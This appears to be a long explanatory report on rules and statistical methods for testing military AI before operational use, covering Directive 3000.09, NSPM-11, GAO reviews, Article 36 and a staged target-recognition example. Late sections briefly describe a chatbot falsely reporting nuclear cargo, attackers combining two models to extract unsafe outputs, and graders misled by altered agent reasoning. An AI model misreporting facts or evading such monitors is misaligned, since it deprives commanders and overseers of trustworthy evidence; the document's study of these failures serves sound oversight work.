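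A ban on fully autonomous weapons also covers only part of the problem. A system whose reviewer has 17 seconds per target is not fully autonomous, but the reviewer may catch hardly any errors. Anthropic does not say in its statement how much time or independent evidence a reviewer should have. The statement also concerns frontier models, while the Swedish drone used a small vision model. A test by the start-up Scout AI in California came closer to what Amodei described. Jacobs reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to smaller models. A drone then destroyed an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack. One attack gives almost no information about the error rate, and the company expected to need at least another year of development.

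Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however well they perform in tests. One reason is that a machine may not recognise when a soldier has gained legal protection by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. The organisation also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's processing of sensor data decide who dies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to resist the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits.

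Opponents of a ban can reply that if such a weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would kill in the same situations, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. None of the trials described so far made this comparison. Good evidence that the weapon killed fewer civilians would answer much of the practical objection, but the ethical objection would remain because it does not depend on how many mistakes the machine makes.

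Even under a ban on targeting people, weapons aimed at objects would still put people at risk, because a launcher has a crew and a model may mistake a bus carrying passengers for a launcher. The Red Cross recommends restricting these weapons rather than banning them, including by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use, and by keeping them away from places where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, which is impossible without a communications link.

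## What do current rules require before operational use?

The main binding rule for US forces is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies throughout the department, but it is policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The Red Cross can urge states to restrict autonomous weapons but cannot require them to.

In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive, with a deadline in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. If it hasn't, the 2023 text still applies.

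### Directive 3000.09

The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group.

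The boundary can become unclear after launch. In a hypothetical example published in Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them individually.

Weapons of every class must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. This is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. According to Just Security, "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the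 right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack can't wait for the review that a planned strike on a building should get. But the vagueness leaves testers without a standard that a system could clearly fail.

The armed services must put weapons through realistic developmental and operational tests, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests should provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for further input. If engineers change the system after its first operational test, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

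The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of this. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but doesn't specify what is acceptable. It also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so its drafters evidently saw a use for numbers but left them to be set later.

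Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use
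- lawyers have completed a review
- its controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment

The last requirement is the closest the directive comes to a test of supervision. An exercise in which operators understood the display and pressed the right button to stop the weapon might satisfy it, even if nobody had measured what share of errors those operators would notice. But the directive defines failure to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, which would justify measuring that share.

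The directive also distinguishes testing from fielding, which means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operations rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A service can therefore run supervised trials without the second approval, but it needs that approval before sending the weapon to war, even if it calls the weapon a demonstration. The weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval.

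### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment

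These weapons still have to pass the department's tests and legal review. The second exemption exists because incoming missiles leave little time for anyone to approve each shot. But Patriot, as US forces used it in 2003, would probably qualify for it. Limiting a weapon to attacking equipment gives people little protection if the weapon can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did.

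In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver provision does not mention the directive's separate testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Supporters of the directive see clarity as its main benefit. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Advocates and experts it interviewed thought these additions turned a vague procedure into one that officials could follow. Developers who know which approvals they need are more likely to ask for them, although clear steps do not define how reliable a weapon must be.

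### Why a chatbot can fall outside the rules

The directive covers only weapon systems. It does not cover a chatbot that reads intelligence reports and suggests which building to strike, even if an officer acts on its answer within minutes. It would almost certainly not have covered the chatbot that falsely reported nuclear components aboard a Chinese ship.

Software such as Maven is a harder case. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include weapon systems that point out potential targets to an operator or help rank targets already selected. If targeting software sends its output straight to a rocket launcher, a lawyer could argue that the two form one weapon system. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that plan military action, and wants the updated directive to settle this.

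Even if the directive did cover such software, it would probably class it as semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the target. The software would then need testing but no senior review. The definition requires the operator to keep control over selecting targets but sets no minimum time for doing so, so a reviewer with 17 seconds per target meets it as well as one with half an hour.

The department's manual on operational testing of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, could have filled part of the gap because it is not limited to weapons. The programmes it covers must follow its required steps, while the department's guidebooks only offer advice. But the manual sets no score that every model must reach, and as issued it excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the chatbot either.

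The department also set out six Responsible AI tenets in a 2021 memo. They cover governance, users' trust, how the department develops and buys AI, checks on requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. They apply to every kind of AI. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed a recent government review of how the department follows the tenets, told NPR that they come from a memo, "so it's not a department instruction". The tenets don't contain a numerical threshold either.

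The tenets are only an expectation for a stand-alone chatbot, but they have more force for weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy, which is the plan for putting the tenets into practice.

A commander who orders a strike must still obey the law of war, whatever a chatbot recommends. Software also needs a security certificate before it can run on a government network, and getting one can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. The certificate shows that the software is secure enough for the network, but not that its answers are right. A chatbot could therefore wait more than a year for approval without anyone measuring its error rate on the task analysts will give it.

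### The official case for speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy was meant to remove delays of this kind. It called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. The directive, the manual and the tenets are all non-statutory, so in principle the board could waive their requirements.

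Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argued in a speech that month that the dangers of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". American procurement is slow, and an AI model that took as long to deliver as a major weapons programme would be useless when it arrived. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 programmes it examined in 2019.

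GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that programmes often cite problems found in tests as a reason for delay. The auditors think the test usually only reveals that the original plan was unrealistic. If a programme assumes that its software will work in snow and learns at the last test that it doesn't, skipping the test would have saved time but not fixed the software.

GAO recommends involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. The department's policies for its largest spending programmes mostly lacked these practices, though its software policies contained more of them. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Scarlet Dragon worked in much the way GAO suggests, with developers revising Maven alongside soldiers. This approach can speed up fielding while producing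 more test evidence.

War on the Rocks accepts that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but argues that a board can waive a requirement without being able to supply the engineers, computing power and test methods needed to evaluate new models every few months. It also argues that haste can slow adoption, because troops avoid software they don't trust. The department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations by its leading AI projects.

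### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the update to Directive 3000.09. Its stated reasons are that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and left the government dependent on single suppliers, while rivals adopted military AI with little regard for human oversight. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

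The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to a definition of human supervision, but the memorandum does not set a level of performance for it.

Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. If properly enforced, this provision could make test results more dependable by stopping suppliers from quietly changing a model's instructions after testing. It also aims to prevent companies from switching off or degrading such systems, a concern that grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

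War on the Rocks complains that the memorandum assigns no office and no funding to this assurance. That is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum gave two officials 120 days to submit standard test methods: the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the funds. But test methods are of little use without people to apply them, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone outside a programme to check a model before troops use it.

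In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects on different grounds, accusing the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties. Some senior officers have also been cautious. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but that people must first be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

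### What Congress has required

Congress has written some requirements into law, mainly for intelligence agencies. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes two sections of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI's performance, including its efficacy, safety and lawfulness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards and benchmarks for models that are widely available to the public, such as ChatGPT. Because these sections are statutory, the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them as it can the department's own rules.

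Toh welcomed the sections but thought them much less detailed than guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024. That guidance named particular risks and told agencies how to reduce them, for instance through independent reviews. NSPM-11 has since rescinded the memorandum behind it. This may have weakened protections less than it seems, because the memorandum also gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards.

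Section 6603 is the closest American law comes to requiring tests of chatbots. But it might not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship episode, because the analyst who used it worked for Special Operations Command, a military command rather than an intelligence agency. If the section did apply, its effect would depend on whether the benchmarks tested the task the analyst gave the chatbot. A high score on general questions would be weak evidence that a chatbot could reliably read classified intelligence on a ship's cargo.

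### How faster approval works in practice

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of all counter-drone systems, whether or not they use AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, so some details may differ.

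Much of this is sensible. A base under attack by drones can't wait months for a second office to repeat a test. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, a purchase counts as a success only once operators can use the system lawfully and safely. Time limits on interim approvals would also force officials to review a system again.

However, the memo makes refusal harder than approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. A busy official who has doubts about limited test results may therefore find it easier to approve. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals too would create a record of the evidence the official relied on.

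### Who checks

The Pentagon's main independent check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which by law approves the operational test plans of major weapons programmes. In May 2025 Hegseth told it to cut civilian staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that other offices already performed. War on the Rocks reports that the office had seven days to carry out the change, lost roughly half its staff, and has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In November 2025 he issued another memo calling for less test oversight across the department.

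The Army, Navy and Air Force can still test those programmes through their own test organisations. But these testers belong to the service that wants the system, and the programmes lose an outside reviewer who could object if a test was too easy. The cut may have removed some duplication, as Hegseth intended. War on the Rocks argues that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, so even the full staff would have struggled to assess them.

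A much smaller unit, the Responsible AI Division, helps the department follow the tenets. GAO found that only three of its 10 authorised posts were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks, or 45 percent, were still incomplete as of April.

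These figures come from a GAO review published on 14 October 2026, which also examined 10 AI projects out of more than 300 under way. They included software for finding targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. GAO surveyed one official for each project. KJZZ reports the answers:

| What officials told GAO | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
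| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first figure is probably the least worrying, although it sounds the most alarming. Any AI system carries some risk in operations, and a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them. The question is what the other four had done. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the misalignment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

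The answers about monitoring are more troubling because, if nobody is watching when a model's performance drops in the field, the first sign may be a mistaken strike. The directive requires a monitoring system before fielding for autonomous weapons that need senior review. But some of the 10 projects may not be weapons, so these answers do not show that anyone broke the directive.

The review's 10 selected projects cannot give a reliable rate for the other 290 or more, and officials were describing their own work. Their answers also concern procedures, so they do not show how often any of the 10 systems is wrong.

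GAO also found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council, where offices share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department said they had difficulties during that time that more collaboration could have eased. GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the division's staffing needs. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed, but GAO told NPR that the department had made neither change by 22 October. GAO presents both changes as ways to speed up adoption, since project teams lose time working out the rules alone when they have nobody to ask.

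### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, including systems that are not weapons, such as chatbots. The ministry has also appointed senior officers to oversee responsible AI, who describe their work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025).

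British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording. This can mean that people supervise the weapon in real time or set limits beforehand. A drone that has lost its communications link could therefore satisfy the policy if officers had chosen its area and targets carefully enough, even though nobody could correct its mistakes during the attack.

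In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Under governability, people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. The principles are political commitments, and each member applies them through its own rules. They give testers in the Latvia targeting trials common terms, but an American and a British tester could both call a system reliable while accepting different error rates.

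### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 applies those rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

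A legal review needs test evidence, because lawyers can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish a tank from an ambulance without knowing how often it confuses them. Article 36 does not specify a test method or an acceptable error rate, and it does not require states to publish their reviews. A review may also depend on supervision. For example, lawyers might conclude that a drone which often mistakes lorries for launchers is lawful as long as an operator confirms each target. They would be relying on an untested safeguard if nobody had measured how many of the drone's mistakes operators catch.

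It is debatable whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that only summarises reports does not look like a means of warfare, but one that chooses most of an air force's targets comes much closer, because it affects who is attacked at least as much as the choice of bomb does.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover a stand-alone chatbot? | Common numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
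| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the US department, with waivers of senior review | No | None |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes, for the programmes it covers | No, because it excludes generative AI | None |
| Responsible AI tenets | No, though the department expects projects to follow them | Yes | None |
| Sections 6602 and 6603 | Yes, for US intelligence agencies | Yes, in those agencies | Left to later standards |
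| NATO principles | Politically, not legally | Yes | None |
| Article 36 | Yes, for states that have joined the protocol | Disputed | None |

UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not produced a treaty after more than a decade. In 2023 a UN policy paper called for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but experts were still debating a draft text in 2025. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can hold up an agreement.

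Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out much of the AI that armed forces already use. Maven suggests targets and people approve them, so under most definitions it is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty that required human control could still affect such systems if it defined control by the time and evidence a person has before approving a target. If it required only a person's approval, a commander could comply even if reviewers accepted nearly everything the software proposed.

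## How much evidence would justify moving from testing to operational use?

Current rules set no common limit on error rates for military AI and no minimum number of trials. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each US armed service chooses its own sample sizes, statistical methods and acceptable risk, so the Navy would have to restart certification for a model the Air Force had already certified. Statistical methods can be used to calculate how many trials are needed to support a claim about an error rate, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

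### What a run without errors proves

Suppose a model is wrong in a fixed share p of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the error rate at which a run of n correct answers would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

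p ≈ 3/n

This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. A model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the run without an error. The true rate may be much lower, so the bound is not a best guess.

| Error-free trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
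| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 9 percent bound applies to the OpenAI models that left the Minab school unmarked in all 32 trials on plain requests. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), software that turns written requirements into engineering models had no failures in 604 cases, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5 percent for prompts and models like those in the test. Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more trials. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting that with 99 percent confidence would take about 46,000 demands without a failure.

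The 1 percent claim needs 299 trials with no errors, or 473 trials with at most one. Testers have to choose between these plans before they start. If they plan 299 trials and add 174 after seeing an error, a model that is wrong in exactly 1 percent of cases has nearly an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

The longer plan is often better, because a test that allows no errors rejects many good models. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent limit being tested, would fail the 299-trial test 26 percent of the time, but would fail the 473-trial test, which allows one error, only 8 percent of the time. Testers can also design tests that allow several errors, using the numerical methods in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023).

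Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. A model that is wrong in 1 percent of cases has about a 40 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in ten attempts. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) adds that developers may have adjusted a system specifically to pass this kind of test. Testers should therefore report every attempt and use cases that the developers have not seen.

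### Adding the supervisor

A model needs fewer trials if supervisors reliably stop some of its errors. Suppose an armed force wants the residual error rate to stay below 0.1 percent. Showing that the model meets this standard by itself takes 2,995 error-free trials. If supervisors catch at least 80 percent of errors, the model's own error rate can be as high as:

0.1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5%

Showing this takes 598 error-free trials, about 2,400 fewer. But those trials don't measure the supervisors' catch rate, because they contained no errors to catch. Testers have to measure it separately by planting errors. If supervisors catch all 14 planted errors, the 95 percent lower bound on their catch rate is just above 80 percent. However, 14 examples can't cover many kinds of error, and a single miss would put the lower bound below 80 percent. With 100 planted errors, supervisors can miss up to 13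 and the lower bound will still be above 80 percent.

Each of these two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 percent, which gives at least 90 percent confidence in the residual error rate. If the force wants 95 percent confidence, it can allow each bound a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, which raises the number of error-free trials required from 598 to 736. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends deciding before the test how to divide the allowed chance of error between the bounds.

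Relying on supervisors saves those 2,400 trials, but if the share of errors they catch fell to 40 percent in operational use, errors could get through in 0.3 percent of cases, three times the limit.

### Trials that are related or unrepresentative

Suppose testers run a model on 3,000 video frames without an error, but the frames show only 30 vehicles. If the model gets each vehicle either right in every frame or wrong in every frame, the test contains only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also warns against counting pages from one bank statement as separate trials.

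The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose 598 error-free trials in the desert support an error rate below 0.5 percent there. If one in ten wartime images shows a forest, and the model is wrong on 20 percent of those, its overall error rate is at least 2 percent.

With older equipment, testers could often fill gaps between tested conditions by assuming that performance changed smoothly. If a radio worked at 10 and 20 kilometres, it would probably work at 15. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that machine-learning models can fail at scattered points within their normal range. It recommends testing worst-case performance separately from average performance, choosing each test based on the previous result. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of these tests that a model fails is not its error rate,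 because the testers chose them to find failures.

### Choosing the threshold

One natural standard is how well people do on the same cases. If analysts working alone misidentify 2 percent of vehicles, a model that misidentifies 1 percent looks like an improvement. For a fair comparison, the analysts should be experienced and have their usual time and information. By that standard, the participants in the Air Force's third planning sprint would set a low bar.

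A model can make fewer errors than people overall and still make more of the worst ones. Suppose that analysts reviewing 10,000 cases make 200 errors, including two in which they mistake an ambulance for a launcher. The model makes 100 errors on the same cases, but ten of them are this mistake. An armed force therefore needs a separate limit for grave errors.

Testers can check such a limit by deliberately collecting the dangerous cases. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a random sample would need about 299,000 vehicles to include 299 ambulances. Gathering images of 299 different ambulances is much easier. If the model labels none of them a launcher, testers can claim that it mistakes fewer than 1 percent of similar ambulances for launchers.

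The acceptable rate also depends on how often people use the model. At 1,000 targets a day, a residual error rate of 0.1 percent means about one mistaken target a day. If a commander would accept only one a month, the rate has to be below about 0.003 percent, and demonstrating this takes about 90,000 error-free trials. A force that cannot run that many trials has to process fewer targets or add another safeguard, such as confirmation from a separate source.

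*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites possible goals of making self-driving cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average human driver. One reason to require a model to be safer than a human is that every copy has the same weakness, so a faulty update can affect every unit that uses the software, whereas a tired analyst endangers people near one set of targets.

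Who bears the risk also matters. An officer who relies on a weak supply forecast mostly puts her own unit's schedule at risk. If she relies on a weak target detector, people who had no say in the decision may die. This justifies a much stricter limit on misidentifying civilians as targets. But a detector tuned so strictly that it misses real launchers endangers soldiers and civilians on her own side, so the force needs a limit on misses too. Engineers can estimate these risks, but political and military leaders should choose the limits and publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

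### A target-recognition aid, stage by stage

An armed force can move a model towards operational use in stages, each with more at risk than the last. In an invented example, an aid draws boxes around possible missile launchers in daytime drone images of open country, and an analyst accepts or rejects each box. The force wants analysts to accept fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary vehicles as launchers. It therefore requires the aid to box fewer than 0.5 percent of ordinary vehicles and the analysts to reject at least 80 percent of wrong boxes. The aid must also find at least 90 percent of launchers and box fewer than 1 percent of protected vehicles, such as ambulances.

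The numbers in the table follow from these limits, except for the monthly check, which is a warning rule. They are illustrations rather than official standards.

| Stage | What happens to the outputs | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nobody acts on them | No more than 1 of 947 ordinary vehicles boxed, none of 299 protected vehicles boxed, and at least 96 of 100 launchers found | A result outside any of these limits |
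| Supervised exercise | Analysts use them on a test range | At least 87 of 100 planted errors caught, and the unit can switch the aid off and carry on | A 14th missed error, or a failed attempt to switch off |
| Limited operational use | One unit uses them as leads and confirms each from a separate source | No more than 1 of 4,742 ordinary vehicles wrongly accepted | A second wrong acceptance, or any protected vehicle accepted |
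| Wider use | Other units use them within the same operating limits | No fixed end point, because monitoring continues | 4 wrong acceptances in a monthly sample of 1,000 ordinary vehicles, or any protected vehicle accepted |

In shadow mode, the aid runs on live drone video while analysts work as usual without seeing its output. Evaluators from outside the programme use later images and other intelligence to identify the objects the aid marked with boxes. They count each vehicle once, even if it appears in many frames. A live feed may show no launchers for weeks, so the evaluators also film real and mock launchers at 100 sites.

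Suppose the aid finds 97 of the launchers and wrongly boxes one fuel truck, which is within the limits. It also boxes two ambulances, so the evaluators stop the trial. The developers retrain the model. The change that corrected the ambulance errors may have made something else worse, so the evaluators repeat all three tests with new images, and the new version passes.

The exercise tests the analysts, whom the force chooses from ordinary users who did not help develop the aid. They work full shifts at wartime speed, with radio traffic, conflicting reports and broken connections. Testers plant 100 wrong boxes at unannounced times, basing them on the aid's own errors where possible. They also count how many correct boxes the analysts reject.

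The testers also give the unit an unannounced order to switch the aid off. They record how long this takes, whether boxes already sent to other units disappear, and whether the analysts can keep working by hand. A working off switch is not enough if the unit has too few people to do the job without the software.

Suppose the analysts catch only 79 of the 100 planted errors, mostly because they miss many near the end of the night shift. The exercise stops, and the commander halves the number of boxes each analyst receives. A second group then catches 90 of 100 new errors. The aid can now move to the next stage, but only at the slower pace, which becomes one of its operating limits.

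In limited operational use, the aid helps one unit find launchers, but nobody may strike a vehicle unless separate intelligence confirms what it is. Independent evaluators take a random sample of 4,742 ordinary vehicles and investigate every box the analysts accepted among them. Most need no investigation, because a vehicle the analysts never accepted can't be a wrong acceptance. To find missed launchers, the evaluators would also have to search a sample of areas without boxes.

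Suppose the evaluators find one wrong acceptance, a water tanker. The separate intelligence prevented a strike, but the evaluators still count the error because they are measuring the aid and its analysts. With one error, the result is within the limit. But if they could not establish what five of the accepted vehicles were, the force could not claim to have met the limit, because at such low rates even a few unresolved cases can decide the result.

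Wider use starts with units that work in the same conditions. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* advises retesting before every move to a different operational environment, so a unit that moves into a forest returns to shadow mode. Monitoring can also miss an increase in wrong acceptances. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain four or more by chance only about 2 percent of the time. If the rate tripled to 0.3 percent, a month's sample would contain four or more only about 35 percent of the time, so the force might need several months to notice. A larger sample would reveal the increase sooner.

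### Retesting after updates

When developers release a new version, the error-free trials of the old one no longer support a claim about the model in use. Testers can rerun stored images and also compare the two versions on new ones. If the versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 images, people can examine those 40 first. This quickly shows what the update changed, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make.

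Stored images also become less useful for testing as developers learn from them. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for a set of test data that is hidden from developers, grows over time, and includes unfamiliar and faulty inputs.

A field unit can run a simpler check. In *How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat*, Levinson (2025) proposes that small teams appoint one person to oversee the quality of a language model's output. This person would keep 20 to 50 test cases for each use, run them after every change to the model or its prompts, and restore the earlier version if quality fell. Levinson, a Space Force officer who has run several software companies, wants teams to be able to do this with little more than a spreadsheet.

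Running a small set of test cases after an update is a good way to find large failures. If the update made the model wrong in 20 percent of cases, 20 test cases would have a 99 percent chance of showing at least one error. If the error rate rose from 0.5 to 2 percent, even 50 test cases would have a 36 percent chance of showing no errors. The check is worth doing because it is fast and needs few resources, but it cannot replace the tests that justified operational use.

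The people supervising the model need retesting too, because the new version may make mistakes they haven't seen before. After a minor update, the force could repeat the planted-error exercise with a small group. After a major one, it should return to shadow mode and then run a full exercise. It has to decide beforehand which changes count as major, because people in a hurry will tend to treat any update as minor.

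Agents' memories can change without an update, so Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the agent exactly as testers approved it and giving it a sample of the fielded agent's live tasks. If the fielded agent starts to behave differently from the copy, testers can investigate. They also recommend reopening the assessment whenever someone adds an agent to a group. In one experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

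### Proposals for testing military agents

The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its system of agents for battle management. Testing by counting trials is harder for agents than for the target-recognition aid, because each trial is a whole task with many steps. If an expert needs half an hour to grade each trial, grading 598 of them takes 299 hours. Automated graders are faster, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised one grader's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

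Repeated runs may not be independent either. Testers can restore the same memory before each run, which makes the results easier to compare, but agents in the field will start each task with different memories. A realistic test needs many starting memories as well as many tasks.

Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods can't support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. They think narrower claims are possible as methods mature. Testers might show, for example, that an agent stays within a defined task, that its results vary between runs by no more than a measured amount, and that separate software blocks forbidden actions before they happen. The last claim is especially useful because testers can check the blocking software without predicting everything the agent might try. They leave the acceptable error rate to the authority that fields the system.

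Courtney would match the approval process to the risk. Chatbots and document summaries would go through 72 hours of automated checks. Intelligence aids and logistics tools that one service had certified would get a 15-day review by the next. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need a full case with evidence, which the services would assess jointly. Courtney would also require testers to attack the systems, and wants quarterly reviews of the department's leading AI projects and yearly updates to the evidence for every fielded system.

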